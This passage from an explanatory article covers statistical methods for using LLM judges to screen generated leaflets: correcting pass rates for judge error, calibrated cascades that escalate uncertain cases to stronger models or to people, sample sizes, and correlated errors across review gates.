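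The correction works poorly when s and f are close. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge can have high overall accuracy and still have a small gap between s and f. The judges tested by Jain and colleagues typically passed at least 96% of valid feedback and more than 75% of invalid feedback. If the rates are 96% and 75%, the gap is 0.21, and an error of one percentage point in the measured pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points after correction.

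The company can also apply the correction to a target. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the acceptable failure rate for the judge's errors. Suppose the company tolerates 5% bad leaflets. A judge that fails 80% of bad leaflets and 10% of good ones should then fail at most

0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 13.5%

These calculations require s and f to be the same in the labelled sample and in later use. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that if they are stable, the company can keep its labelled sample when it changes the generator. If it changes the judge, it can run the new judge on the old sample without new human labels.

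The stability assumption can fail. In the tests by Ullah and Serwadda, the best single judge had a gap between s and f of just under 0.4 across all the queries, but more than 0.8 on those written by one model. The company should therefore check at least a small fresh sample of a new generator's leaflets. Even a perfect correction gives only the number of bad leaflets, so the company would still have to review each leaflet to find them.

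### Escalating uncertain cases

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use labelled examples to decide when to trust a judge. Each judge chooses the better of two texts and estimates how likely people are to agree with that choice. If a judge's confidence is too low, a stronger judge takes over. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

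The confidence threshold comes from a sample that people have already judged:

1. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people.
2. Start with a very high threshold and find the cases where the judge's confidence reaches it.
3. Calculate the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible given the number of disagreements in those cases.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the plausible disagreement rate exceeds 10%.

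The cautious estimate in the third step allows for luck in the sample. As long as new cases resemble the sample, it guarantees a chosen probability, here 90%, that agreement on the cases the system judges will reach the target.

The judge models were overconfident, so their stated confidence was unreliable. The researchers instead prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement.

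Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of summaries. They used 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Tests that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

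The cascade met its guarantee but left 44% of the pairs without a verdict. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 80%, it judged 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those. The models are old, and newer ones might leave fewer pairs undecided.

The guarantee holds even if the judges' errors are not independent, because the method measures disagreement directly. But the guarantee covers only the average case, and a template error could be among the disagreements it permits. The method also measures agreement with people, who may lack the information to notice an error.

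Strict targets need large samples. If 300 randomly chosen leaflets are labelled and none is bad, the result supports a limit of about 1% on the share of bad leaflets. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 leaflets, again with none bad.

### Several gates in a row

Many pipelines send a text through several gates, such as a fact check, a style review and a final approval. A text must pass all of them, so the gates together work like an any-fail panel.

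Suppose 10% of leaflets are bad and each of three gates catches 80% of bad leaflets. If the gates miss different ones independently, the share of all leaflets that are bad and accepted is

0.10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08%

If all three gates miss the same leaflets, the share of bad leaflets accepted is 0.10 × 0.2 = 2% of the total, the same as with one gate. Out of 100,000 leaflets, 2,000 bad ones are accepted, compared with 80 if the gates are independent. But independent gates also reject more good leaflets. If each rejects 10% of them, the three together reject 27%.

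Most pipelines are probably between these extremes. Suppose again that 10% of bad leaflets get past every gate, and that each gate catches eight out of nine of the others. Each gate would still catch 80% of bad leaflets if it reviewed every leaflet, but later gates review only what earlier ones passed.

| Gate | Bad leaflets that arrive, per 1,000 bad leaflets | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
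| First | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Second | 200 | 89 | 44% |
| Third | 111 | 10 | 9% |

About 101 of the 1,000 bad leaflets pass all three gates, compared with eight if the errors were independent. The company would not discover this by testing each gate separately on the same set of bad leaflets, because each would catch 80% of them. It should test the second and third gates on bad leaflets that have passed the earlier gates. If the third gate catches only 9% of the bad leaflets that reach it, a check that uses different information would probably be a better use of the money.
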